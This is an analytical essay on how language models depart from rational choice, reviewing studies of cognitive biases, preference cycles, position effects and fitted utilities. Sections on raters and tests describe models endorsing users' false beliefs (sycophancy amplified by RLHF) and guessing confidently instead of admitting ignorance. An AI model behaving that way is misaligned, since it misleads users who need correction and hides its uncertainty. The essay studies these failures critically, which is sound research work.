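These percentages are not error rates, because some of the questions rest on a doubtful norm. In the example for representativeness, you meet an electrician and a therapist, one in overalls and the other in dress clothes, and have to say which is the therapist. Knipper and colleagues class "the one in dress clothes" as biased, on the grounds that either person is equally likely to be the therapist. But clothes are evidence of a person's job. Suppose electricians are twice as likely as therapists to wear overalls, and therapists twice as likely as electricians to wear dress clothes. By Bayes' rule, the person in dress clothes is then four times as likely as the other to be the therapist. This answer does not neglect base rates, because they are equal and resemblance is the only other information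 available. There may be good moral reasons for a model not to guess people's jobs from their clothes, but doing so is consistent with the laws of probability.

The example for risky choices has a similar flaw. It offers a sure 100 coins or a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 150 coins on average, and the researchers class the sure 100 as the biased choice. But that choice can be consistent with expected utility theory. For example, someone who owns 60 coins and values every doubling of her wealth equally should take the sure 100.

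The framing example is a clearer case of error. If one surgeon has an 11% mortality rate and another an 83% success rate, a patient who picks the second accepts a survival rate six percentage points lower, provided that "success" means survival. This may help explain why o4-mini did so much better on framing than on representativeness, where some of the answers in its 28% may be sensible.

Malberg and colleagues avoid some of these problems by asking each question in two versions and measuring the difference between the answers, so a model is not penalized for a single defensible choice. Their anchoring test still has a weakness. A manager must decide what share of a budget to allocate, and one version first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than, say, 87%. The researchers drew that number at random, but the prompt doesn't say so. In ordinary conversation, someone who asks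 about 87% probably has a reason to think the right figure is close to that. Tversky and Kahneman's participants had watched the wheel of fortune stop, so they had much less reason to treat its number as informative.

The newest models in the study by Knipper and colleagues date from the first half of 2025, well behind the reasoning models of late 2026. In similar work, *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) ran experiments designed for people on several prominent families of models to see whether they show biases in economic and financial decisions and how to correct those biases.

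### Memorised puzzles

The Linda problem and similar puzzles appear in many textbooks and web pages, so a language model's training data probably included them, along with the correct answers and explanations of why people get them wrong. A model may therefore answer correctly by reproducing what was in that data. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, who kept the puzzles' original wording, checked how often seven models named the puzzle they were given. Six named the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a game show, in at least some runs, and GPT-4 did so in nine out of ten. Only Bard named the Linda problem, and no model named any of the others. This is a weak test, because a model can reproduce an answer from its training data without naming the puzzle.

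Some of the other evidence suggests that the models were recalling answers. GPT-4 never named the Monty Hall problem when given its easier, less familiar version. The models also generally did better on the classic tasks than on the easier variants, and Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi think this may be because the classic tasks were in the training data. They also cite Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz, who found that small changes in wording could make GPT-3 much worse at such tasks. Memorisation therefore mostly casts doubt on the good results, because it can make a model look more rational on famous puzzles than it would be on a new problem of the same kind.

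Memorization of existing test problems is a poor explanation of the bad results, because the biases also appear in new material. Dasgupta and colleagues wrote new problems to avoid memorization, some with invented words such as "kleegs" and "feps", and still found that Chinchilla reasoned better about believable things. Malberg and colleagues also wrote their own scenarios, as did Knipper and colleagues.

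New wording does not remove the problem entirely, because a model's training data may contain the lesson behind a question even if it doesn't contain the question. In one of Knipper and colleagues' scenarios, someone is deciding whether to fly after hearing about a plane crash. The answer from Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, was that flying is statistically one of the safest ways to travel. That is correct, but it is also one of the most frequently repeated facts about risk. The models' low rates of availability bias may partly reflect how well known such facts are. A fairer test would vividly describe a risk that is rarely discussed elsewhere.

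## How training produces departures from rational choice

A departure counts as ecologically rational only if someone can show that a specific rule does well in a specific environment, by a stated measure of success. Take-the-best meets this standard for judging which of two German cities has the larger population, where the measure is the share of pairs it gets right. Language models are harder to judge because they have several environments: the text of pretraining, the raters and scored tasks of post-training, and actual use.

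| Environment | Measure of success | A rule that can score well |
|---|---|---|
| Text corpus | Probability given to the token that came next | Answer as most writers would |
| Human raters | How often raters prefer the answer | Agree with the user |
| Reward-based tasks | Score from an automatic check | Guess when unsure |
| Actual use | Whether the answer helps the user | Be correct and consistent, and admit ignorance |

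A rule can do well in one environment and badly in another. Training text, ratings and task scores change the network directly, but a failure in actual use usually changes it only if developers notice and retrain the model. So anyone who defends a departure from rational choice as adaptive has to explain which environment it fits and why users should care about that environment.

The defence also needs a test, because almost any mistake would be sensible in some invented environment. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) ran one in *Lost in the Middle*. Language models often miss a fact in the middle of a long input that they would have found at the beginning or the end, much as people do with lists. Salvatore and colleagues trained three small models from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns. Models that had to recall the whole list tended to start from the beginning, and models that had to recall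 only the last few words did best near the end. When the researchers trained two of these models, both GPT-2, on the two tasks together, recall was worst in the middle.

Training demands can therefore produce the pattern, but they are only part of the cause. T5, a model that reads its input in both directions, learned the whole-list task without favouring the beginning, while an older kind of network that reads from left to right did favour it. Salvatore and colleagues call the pattern an optimal adaptation within the limits of the architecture. "Optimal" seems too strong, since a larger Llama model recalled nearly everything under the same combined training. The smaller models recalled less, and the training tasks determined which positions in the list they recalled poorly.

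### Predicting many authors at once

A preference cycle can fit the text corpus even if every author in it is perfectly coherent. Suppose that equal thirds of the authors rank three options as follows:

- A > B > C
- B > C > A
- C > A > B

Suppose two thirds of the people who wrote the training text prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A model that predicts the majority choice in each pair is right two times in three, the best possible without knowing who the author is, but its choices form a cycle. If it kept to the ranking A > B > C, it would be right two times in three on the first two pairs and one time in three on A against C, for an average of 5/9, or 56%. No other coherent ranking does better, so coherence would lower its accuracy by 11 percentage points.

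The rule, the environment and the measure are all explicit here, and the cycle succeeds by that measure. But it fails when people use the model, because someone who wants advice about A, B and C gets a recommendation that depends on which pair they ask about. A trader could also run the money pump on the model.

The illustration simplifies how a language model works. Pretraining rewards accurate probabilities, so a well-trained model would give A a probability of 2/3 against B and would choose it about two times in three. Three separate answers would then form a cycle with probability (2/3)³ + (1/3)³ = 1/3. Within a single text, however, earlier choices narrow down who the author could be. If the author chooses A over B, they must be from the first or the third group. If they then choose B over C, only the first group remains, and a good predictor will predict A over C. A perfect predictor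 of texts by single authors would therefore never produce a cycle within one text. The mixture of authors can explain why a model contradicts itself between conversations, but it explains contradictions within one conversation poorly.

The example is a version of the Condorcet paradox, known to voting theorists since the eighteenth century. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) apply it to human raters in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. Developers commonly use raters' comparisons to train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a single score, and then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. Scores rank answers from highest to lowest, so they cannot represent a cycle. Liu and colleagues prove that, ties aside, a reward model can match the majority's preferences if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. In a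 simulation with three answers, about 6% of the ways of dividing raters among the six possible rankings gave a cycle. With many answers, at least one cycle is almost certain under fairly mild assumptions about how rankings vary.

If the three groups above were raters, a standard reward model would give A, B and C equal scores, because their positions are symmetrical. So the disagreement that produces a cycle in pretraining cannot produce a reward for one here. The scores are coherent, but they wrongly imply indifference in every pair, when the majority prefers one option.

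*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* reports a test of whether real models contain such a mixture. Seven models repeatedly compared pairs drawn from 50 jokes, 50 people whom a runaway car might kill, 50 American cities by population and 50 isotopes by half-life. The researchers then tried to predict the models' choices on pairs they had held back, using either one noisy ranking or a mixture of up to five. In most cases the mixture predicted at least as well as the single ranking, and it helped most on the moral dilemmas and the half-lives.

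This partly supports the idea that a model averages over several points of view, but the details only partly fit the explanation that it learned those views from a mixture of authors. People's answers to the moral dilemmas also split into several rankings. The largest, with 59% of the weight, tended to favor protecting children and pregnant women, and another, with 26%, favored protecting doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B, a recent Google model, had a single ranking that resembled the largest human one. If it learned from a mixture of authors, later training or something else removed the minority rankings.

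A mixture of rankings can also fit well on factual questions, where there are no competing values to represent, so a good fit is weak evidence about where the rankings came from. Denver is the 19th largest American city, but DeepSeek-R1 14B placed it 41st in its main ranking and third in two others, which together had 41% of the weight. A cycle over populations must contain a mistake, whatever the writers in the corpus believed, and the researchers call this structured confusion.

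### What raters and tests reward

Human raters can reward a model for agreeing with the user. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how this happens (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and sycophancy here means endorsing a user's false belief). In the idealised version of this training, the probability of each answer is multiplied by exp(β × reward) and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The number β measures how hard the training pushes. If all agreeing answers earn the same reward, and all correcting answers earn another, then

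odds of agreeing after training = odds before × exp(β × extra reward for agreeing).

Suppose the pretrained model endorses a certain false belief 30% of the time. The rate rises to 54% if β times the extra reward is 1, and to 76% if it is 2. For the same two values, a model that starts at 1% reaches only about 3% and 7%. Ratings therefore add the most errors where the pretrained model was undecided.

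Agreeing with the user is a rule that pleases raters who like agreement but serves users badly when they need correcting. A user's opinion can be evidence, so a model isn't necessarily wrong to give it some weight. But the extra reward for agreement comes from the raters' preference, which has nothing to do with how often users are right. Checking whether raters agree with one another may not reveal the problem because, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out, raters who work under the same conditions can share a bias.

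An automatic check would not reward a model for agreeing with a wrong sum, but it can reward guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, note that most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, and an admission of ignorance earns none. In use, a wrong answer often does harm. If it costs the user four times what a right answer gains, then answering is worthwhile only when

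p − 4(1 − p) > 0,

that is, when the chance p of being right exceeds 80%. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

A guess would do less harm if the model marked it as a guess, but according to *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models expressed no doubt in 75.3% of their wrong answers. Answers that expressed doubt were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for those that did not, so the warning is only slightly useful.

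The arithmetic about guessing is beyond dispute, and it clearly shows how a rule can fit one environment and fail in another. It is less certain how much of the guessing this arithmetic explains. Kalai and colleagues also show that pretraining alone would produce false statements, even from an error-free corpus, because some facts follow no pattern and appear too rarely to learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the corpus appear exactly once, they expect a pretrained model to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Those errors come from missing information, and test scoring only makes the model less likely to answer "I don't know".

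### Where the biases come from

Several stages of training could thus produce departures, and it would help to know which matters most. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) separated the effects of pretraining, chance and fine-tuning, the part of post-training that uses example answers. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two data sets, Tulu-2 and Flan, which developers had originally used to fine-tune OLMo and T5 respectively. They ran each of the four combinations with three random seeds, which affect such things as the order of the examples, producing 12 models.

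They scored every model on 32 biases, 30 of them from the tests by Malberg and colleagues. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the model showed the expected bias. Models with the same fine-tuning data should have similar scores if that data caused the biases, while models with the same pretrained base should have similar scores if pretraining caused them.

The scores grouped better by pretrained base than by fine-tuning data. On a standard measure of how well a grouping fits, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no separation, grouping by base scored 0.104, grouping by fine-tuning data 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. Comparing scenario by scenario gave 0.066 for base and 0.034 for data. Changing the random seed shifted some individual biases substantially, but averaging over three seeds restored most of the original pattern. Itzhak and colleagues found the same ordering in versions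 of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

The direction of the result is convincing, though 0.104 is a low score and the groups overlap heavily. The paper's title, which has the biases "planted" in pretraining, needs more care. Here are the scores for three biases before and after each model's original fine-tuning:

| Bias | OLMo before | OLMo after | T5 before | T5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
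| Excess preference for certain outcomes | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias on valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias on invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

The pretrained models showed almost no bias on these tests. Fine-tuning brought it out, and on two of the three tests it pushed OLMo and T5 in opposite directions. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the models' fine-tuning data, most of the OLMo versions still scored negative on those two tests and most of the T5 versions still scored positive. Pretraining seems to leave a disposition that shows only after fine-tuning has taught the model to answer questions.

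OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size, so "pretraining" in this study means everything about the base model, including the text it learned from. The fine-tuning used only example answers, so the experiment cannot measure the influence of raters or task rewards. It also did not test whether the biases help a model predict text. The experiment traces much of the cause to the base model, but does not show whether that model had adapted to its corpus, copied people's mistakes, or simply had a flaw.

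### Copying people

Some departures may be plain imitation. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, described people's choices to GPT-4o and to Qwen 2.5, an open Chinese model, and then asked the models to make choices of their own. They expected the models to copy people less when copying was expensive. This held in only two of the four studies:

| Study | What the models read | Did they copy less when it cost more? |
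|---|---|---|
| 1 | People prefer one of two equally valuable currencies | Yes |
| 2 | People choose the larger of two sums, always in the same currency | Yes |
| 3 | People in an experiment are averse to losses, or seek gains | Not consistently |
| 4 | Research papers on loss aversion | No such test reported |

In the first study, the prompt said that Tenits and Tanas trade one for one, but that people prefer 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a sure sum in one currency and a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal chance. When the sure sum was 10, so that copying people's preference cost nothing, the models took it in the currency people preferred but not in the other in 37.5% of runs. When the sure sum was 5, they did so in 17.0% of runs. Yechiam and Tarabeih accept that copying may be reasonable here, because people might have an unknown reason to favour one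 currency.

In the second study, people chose 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas. Anyone who simply wanted more money would do the same, so the choice alone is no evidence that they preferred Tenits. The models still favoured Tenits about as strongly as before, and in its written answers GPT-4o always inferred that people preferred them. Yechiam and Tarabeih treat this as a failure of logic, but the prompt also said that people "tend to treat them differently" and offered the choices as examples. A cooperative reader would take that sentence to mean that people like Tenits better, which is the kind of inference Gigerenzer defends.

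The third study used bets on a coin toss, with a gain of $6 on one side and a loss of $2 to $7 on the other. Loss aversion means weighting a loss more heavily than an equal gain, and it is usually measured by the ratio of the two weights. GPT-4o's ratio was about 1.24 after it read about loss-averse people and 1.07 after it read about gain-seeking people. Qwen's ratios were 1.74 and about 0.93. It made no difference whether the experiment the models read about had 10,583 participants or 43, which Yechiam and Tarabeih take as a sign of shallow copying.

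That inference is a little hasty. When the possible loss was $5, 40% of people accepted the bet in one description and 80% did in the other, a gap too wide to be chance even with 43 people. The small sample therefore justifies only a slight discount. A better objection is that other people's choices give no information about the value of a bet on a fair coin. The effect of cost was also irregular, since people's reported behaviour influenced GPT-4o more when the possible loss was $5, where refusing the bet gives up 50 cents on average, than when it was $6, where refusing costs nothing.

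The fourth study bears most directly on the claim that models copy a bias even when the text they read calls it a bias. Models read the abstract of one of three reviews of research on loss aversion. Without an abstract, GPT-4o's loss-aversion ratio, the weight it gave losses relative to gains, was 1.09. The ratio was 1.79 after a review that put the human ratio at 1.96, and 1.04 after one that put it at 1.07. At 1.79, a model turns down an even chance of winning $6 or losing $4, a bet worth $1 on average. Qwen's ratio moved much less between the same two reviews, from 1.05 to 1.17.

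Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that papers about biases could become self-fulfilling prophecies. But their prompt told the models to answer "using only the information provided below", so some of the copying came from following that instruction. They also changed the prompt rather than the training data, so the studies are indirect evidence about where a model's existing biases come from.

The studies do support imitation as an explanation. Copying people's reported choices helps a model predict text about people, but it is a poor way to advise a user who wants to know whether to take a bet. The imitation was easy to weaken, however. When GPT-4o considered all the bets together, people's reported behaviour affected its choices only where the loss equalled the gain, so copying did not make the choice worse.

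### Faithful to a skewed sample

A model can also go wrong by learning accurately from a sample that misrepresents the world. The psychologist Klaus Fiedler used the term metacognitive myopia for a similar weakness in people, who make good use of the information in front of them but rarely ask how it was selected or whether it is valid. Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter (2024), in *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models*, propose that language models have the same weakness because they lack monitoring (checking where information came from) and control (correcting for it). They list five symptoms:

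- giving weight to invalid sources;
- treating repetition as if it were new evidence;
- neglecting base rates when a prompt selects part of the evidence;
- favouring whatever people have written about most;
- confusing a pattern across groups with a pattern inside each group.

In their example of repetition, three collections of text contain six different arguments for cutting military spending and four for raising it. All four arguments for raising it appear in every collection, which makes 12 mentions. Only two of the arguments for cutting it appear in all three, and the other four appear once each, which makes 10. A model that counts mentions will lean towards raising spending, although there are more arguments for cutting it.

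A skewed sample can produce a framing effect. Suppose the press publishes 200 favourable and 100 unfavourable items about the governing party, and half as many of each about the opposition. A voter who asks a model trained on this coverage about the parties' advantages will hear more in favour of the government, while one who asks about their disadvantages will hear more against it. Both answers reflect the corpus accurately, but the model should have compared the proportions of praise and criticism, which are the same for both parties.

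The proposal explains how a rule can fit the training corpus and still be a fault in use. However, Scholten and colleagues support this theory with examples and other people's findings, not an experiment of their own. They also overstate it when they write that a model treats its training text as true by default. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what a given kind of source will contain, and to do that well it must learn to distinguish a conspiracy website from a medical journal. It is harder for the model to apply this distinction when somebody asks a plain question.

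Models can monitor their own knowledge to some extent. Scholten and colleagues themselves cite Kadavath and others, who trained a model to estimate whether it knew the answer to a question. The model did this accurately on familiar kinds of task but had trouble with new ones. Scholten and colleagues suggest remedies that include such estimates and a measure of each source's reliability built into the network. They think the problem is worse in models than in people but easier to fix.

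### Choosing like people without copying them

If imitation were the whole explanation, a network that had never seen human choices would not choose as people do. In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) trained such networks. They first had Claude 2, a language model from Anthropic, invent thousands of small, realistic problems, such as predicting a person's weight from the calories they eat. The targets were meant to be the true values, and no human answers were used. Training across all these problems, called meta-learning, taught each network to learn a new problem from a few examples. It gave the network a prior that reflects what realistic problems are usually like.

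About 75% of the generated relationships between two quantities were straight lines, and most of those sloped upwards and passed close to zero. Like people, the trained network learned rising lines more easily than falling ones, and guessed too low when it had to extend a line beyond the examples it had seen. These low guesses are errors in the experiment, but they are reasonable in the environment the network was trained in, where most lines pass close to zero.

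Jagadish and colleagues also looked at choices between two options with several features. Earlier experiments had shown that people change their strategy according to what they know:

| What people know about the features | Strategy | Concentration of the network's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Their order of importance | Rely on one feature | 0.34 |
| Whether each counts for or against | Weight all features equally | 0.07 |
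| Neither | Weight features by importance | 0.18 |

Jagadish and colleagues trained a separate network on each type of problem. The last column gives the Gini coefficient of the weights, which is zero when all the weights are equal and higher when a few features dominate. The networks followed the human pattern. The first strategy resembles take-the-best and the second is tallying, though nobody had programmed either rule into the networks. When neither people nor networks had any such hints, the network was the best available account of choices for about 73% of participants in an experiment with two features and 63% in one with four.

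This is the best evidence here for adaptation, since the networks had no human choices to copy, but it has two weak points. First, Claude learned from human writing, so the problems it invented may reflect people's beliefs about calories and weight as well as the facts. Jagadish and colleagues partly addressed this by checking the general shape of the problems against real data sets. Second, networks trained on problems the researchers designed by hand showed the same three strategies, so the strategies seem to follow from the type of problem, while the realistic content matters more for predicting individual choices.

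*Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024) used even less human material. It describes small models that were trained only on arithmetic, and whose internal states helped predict how people choose between gambles and between earlier and later payments. But the researchers used human data to fit the link between those states and the choices. The result therefore shows that arithmetic training produces information useful for predicting people's choices, but not that the models would choose as people do on their own.

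Neither study shows that a chatbot's human-like answers arise in the same way. A chatbot's training data contains both the structure of everyday problems and many records of how people handled them, including their mistakes, so adapting to the problems and imitating the people would often produce the same answer. When Jagadish and colleagues used language models directly to predict human choices, the models did worse than the networks trained on realistic problems.

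## Whether larger models choose more consistently

If language models departed from rational choice mainly because they lacked ability, larger models should do so less. Larger models do violate transitivity less often, at least when the options are far apart in value. The pattern is less clear when researchers use options that are close in value, swap the order of the options, or describe the same money first as a gain and then as a loss. On questions about gains and losses, larger models have sometimes departed from expected utility theory more than smaller ones, and in the same direction as people.

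### Fitting a utility function

If an agent can compare every pair of options and its preferences are transitive, we can give each option a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the higher number. Language models sometimes answer the same question differently, so researchers fit a version that allows for chance. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, assumed that the utility of an outcome x varies between answers, following a normal distribution with average μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x). The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

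P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ(x)² + σ(y)²] ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If x has an average utility of 1, y has an average of 0, and both have a standard deviation of 0.5, the model should choose x about 92% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and had models choose between two at a time. They usually asked each question ten times and always used both orders. The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so they started with a random sample and kept adding pairs that looked close in utility and included rarely used outcomes. An algorithm then adjusted the averages and standard deviations until the predicted probabilities matched the model's choices as closely as possible. To check the result, they counted how often the fitted utilities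 correctly predicted the model's usual choice on held-out pairs. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) applies the same method to 144 scenarios, few enough to compare all 10,296 pairs.

To count cycles, researchers draw three outcomes at random and check whether the model prefers the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. The three pairwise choices can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so an agent that chose by coin toss would produce a cycle in 25% of triples.

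In the largest of the 23 models that Mazeika and colleagues tested, preference cycles fell below 1%. Fitted utilities also predicted choices better in larger models. Larger models followed expected utility theory more closely: the utility of a lottery, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, was closer to the average utility of its prizes. These are large improvements, but all the models date from 2023 and 2024. The larger ones were often newer and better trained, so the trend isn't purely an effect of size.

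Random triples are also an easy test, because their options are rarely close. Any model that understands the sentences will prefer a kayak to an asteroid impact. The laptop shopper's choices formed a cycle because her options were close enough for small differences to matter. A model could therefore have a cycle rate below 1% on random triples and a much higher rate on close options.

### Outcomes that improve in small steps

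Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested closer options. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, changing only one property. The example in their instructions was a generator that ranged from poor to excellent. After people and another model checked the results, the researchers kept 100 sets, each containing the original outcome and its six variants. They then compared all seven versions in each set with the same 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each.

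Anyone who prefers a mediocre generator to some other outcome should also prefer an excellent generator to it. So as the generator improves, the share of comparisons it wins should never fall. Each ladder and each unrelated statement together give one curve of seven win rates, or 3,000 curves per model. The percentages below are the share of curves with no fall at any step:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
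|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

In the GPT-5.4 family, reasoning mattered more than size. The smallest model with reasoning did better than the largest without it, and the middle-sized model did best in both columns. Reasoning helped other models little, and it made GLM-4.5 worse. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 60.0%, slightly above the full GPT-5.4 with reasoning. These results don't support the claim that larger models choose more consistently. However, companies often train their small models on the output of larger ones, which complicates the comparison.

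The test is so strict that a whole curve fails if the model picks the generator in 18 of 20 comparisons at one step and 17 at the next. The average score over all 16 configurations was 59.5%, which would mean no fall at about 92% of steps if falls were equally likely at every step and independent of one another. Not every fall creates a preference cycle, in which a model prefers the mediocre generator to a holiday, the excellent generator to the mediocre one, and the holiday to the excellent generator. A fall from 90% to 85% doesn't create one, because the model still usually picks the generator.

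The test is lenient in one respect, because a flat curve passes. Someone who would rather save a species than own any generator should have a flat curve, but so would a model that ignored the improvements. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, yet only 58.0% of its curves showed a statistically reliable trend. GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning had one of the lowest scores, although 86.1% of its curves showed a reliable trend. Turning reasoning on lowered the share of curves with a reliable trend in all three GPT-5.4 models, so part of their gain in score may come from flatter curves.

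When Ajayi and colleagues had models compare steps of the same ladder directly, the models picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. Their choices did not always match this ranking when they compared the same steps with something else. Consistency was lowest on personal freedom and religion, and Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training data. That would fit the idea that a model learns from many authors at once, but the evidence is limited, since only three ladders concerned personal freedom and one concerned religion.

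Preferences look more orderly when outcomes differ in a simple quantity. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for outcomes such as saving a given number of people from one country. Within each country, religion or animal species, utility rose almost perfectly with the number saved (average rank correlation 0.9998). Numbers are easier to compare than qualities, and a fitted utility combines many choices, so it hides the small reversals that Ajayi and colleagues counted.

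### Answers that depend on position

GPT-4o answered "A" when offered a choice between $3,000 and a car, whichever option came first. When Mazeika and colleagues raised the sum to $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it chose the car in both. They concluded that the model always answers "A" when it is indifferent but has to choose. They therefore averaged over both orders, which turns such answers into an even split, and the fitted utilities then predicted held-out choices much better.

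A simpler explanation fits these facts equally well. The model may have a slight bias towards whichever option comes first. This bias would decide the answer only when the two options were close in value, and averaging over both orders would cancel it and improve the fit. If so, the bias is a small fault, and the model need not be "expressing" anything through it.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found strong position effects in newer models as well. They had 12 models choose between investment portfolios described by an expected return and a standard deviation, without writing out any reasoning. When the two portfolios were identical, nine of the models gave one label more than 95% of the probability on average. This does no harm when the options are identical, but when they are nearly identical, the order in which they are listed can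 determine which one the model chooses.

Buchanan and Foster corrected for position before they tested transitivity. Their article gives scores from 0.957 to 1.000, but their results list Claude 4.5 Haiku at 0.857, so the true range is wider. A score of 1 means that whenever a model preferred A to B and B to C, it also preferred A to C. Portfolios are an easy case because each has only two numbers and one formula can rank them all.

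Results were worse for moral choices. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five models pairs of short scenarios and asked which was morally worse. Each scenario violated one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for people's physical safety. The researchers built six sets of scenarios, from most to least severe, and presented every set in both orders, which made 60 sets of 21 choices across the five models. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model, so variation between repeated runs did not affect the results.

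A set passed the weakest test if one ranking of the seven principles matched the model's more likely answer on every pair. Thirty-six of the 60 sets passed, whereas about one in 416 would pass if the answers were coin tosses. But only eight passed when the model had to choose the higher-ranked principle at least 90% of the time on every pair.

The models could instead have been drawing on a mixture of several rankings, as *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* suggests. This can also be tested. If a model always judges disloyalty worse than unfairness, and unfairness worse than disrespect, then every ranking in the mixture must place disloyalty as worse than disrespect, and the model should never judge disrespect worse than disloyalty. Only 13 of the 60 sets were consistent with any mixture of rankings. A mixture can still predict most of a model's choices well,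 because errors small enough to have little effect on its predictions can still fail this test.

Reversing the order of the scenarios changed the ranking, or the places where it broke down, in 26 of 30 cases. In one set, Grok ranked violations of physical care as the worst of the seven in one order and the second least bad in the other. GPT-5.2 was the most stable model, but it gave the same result in both orders for only three of its six sets. Only the scenarios and their order differed between sets. Order has no moral relevance, so letting it change these results is a fault on almost any view of rationality.

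Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's answers over all six levels of severity and both orders. Four of the five models appeared to have a consistent ranking, and the four rankings were nearly the same. None matched a ranking that the same model had produced on any single set. This casts some doubt on the low rate of cycles that Mazeika and colleagues reported, since they also averaged over both orders first. Averaging is a sensible way to estimate what a model tends to prefer, but a user normally asks once and gets the answer for that one order.

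### An option nobody should want

Rational-choice theorists also hold that adding a clearly inferior option should not change how someone chooses between the others. Buchanan and Foster tested a demanding version of this norm, the independence of irrelevant alternatives. They added a third portfolio with a lower return and more risk than either of the first two, and measured whether the odds between those two changed. Their index is

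2 / (1 + the factor by which the odds changed),

so it is 1 when the odds stay the same and approaches 0 as the change grows. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.920, which corresponds to a change in the odds of about 17%. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.122, which corresponds to a change by a factor of about 15.

The 12 models include three pairs that differ mainly in size:

| Smaller → larger model | Transitivity | Independence of irrelevant alternatives |
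|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B → 14B | 0.957 → 0.983 | 0.644 → 0.322 |
| Llama 3.1 8B → 70B | 0.994 → 1.000 | 0.920 → 0.763 |
| GPT-4o mini → GPT-4o | 1.000 → 1.000 | 0.586 → 0.301 |

In every pair, the larger model was at least as transitive as the smaller one but more easily swayed by a useless option. The greater sway may partly come from how the index works. The larger Qwen and Llama models reacted about twice and four times as strongly to any difference in value, so the same small shift in value would move their odds further. That can't explain the OpenAI pair, because GPT-4o reacted slightly less strongly than its smaller version. Three pairs are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a larger model can do better than a smaller one on one norm and worse on another.

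A change in a model's odds of choosing an option often doesn't change its choice. If the odds of choosing the better portfolio fall from 1,000 to one to 100 to one, the model will still almost always choose it. Buchanan and Foster therefore conclude that the models' rankings are fairly stable but the strength of their preferences is not, and that the instability is visible only in close decisions.

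### Rankings that do not work as incentives

Mazeika and colleagues describe their fitted utilities as evidence that models have value systems that guide their actions. To support this, they asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. That rate is well below 100%, and naming a painting is still a stated preference, much like answering "A" or "B", rather than an action.

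Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models' preferences affect the quality of their work. They first fitted utilities for seven models and four kinds of outcome, and the utilities predicted held-out choices with 94.4% accuracy on average. Then they had the models write essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations from Chinese. They told each model that if its text was judged the best, a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome, which came from the top or bottom third of that model's ranking. Three other models judged pairs of texts without knowing which outcomes had been promised.

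| What the prompts compared | How often the judges preferred the former |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high or one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| A plea for extra effort or none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

The 51.2% is no better than chance, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. The other rows show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges could tell the difference. Turning on reasoning for the essays made no difference. Larger gaps in utility did not reliably produce better texts, even though some of the outcomes involved saving a thousand lives.

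The models wrote worse when the outcome was harmful, possibly because their training taught them to avoid assisting with anything harmful. They therefore took some notice of the offer, which partly answers the objections that they may not have believed in the sponsor or that a good translator works equally hard whoever benefits. The experiment is good evidence that a ranking fitted to a model's choices need not motivate it elsewhere. That lack of motivation would not protect the model from the money pump, however, because a trader needs only its choices.

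### More rational about facts, more human about money

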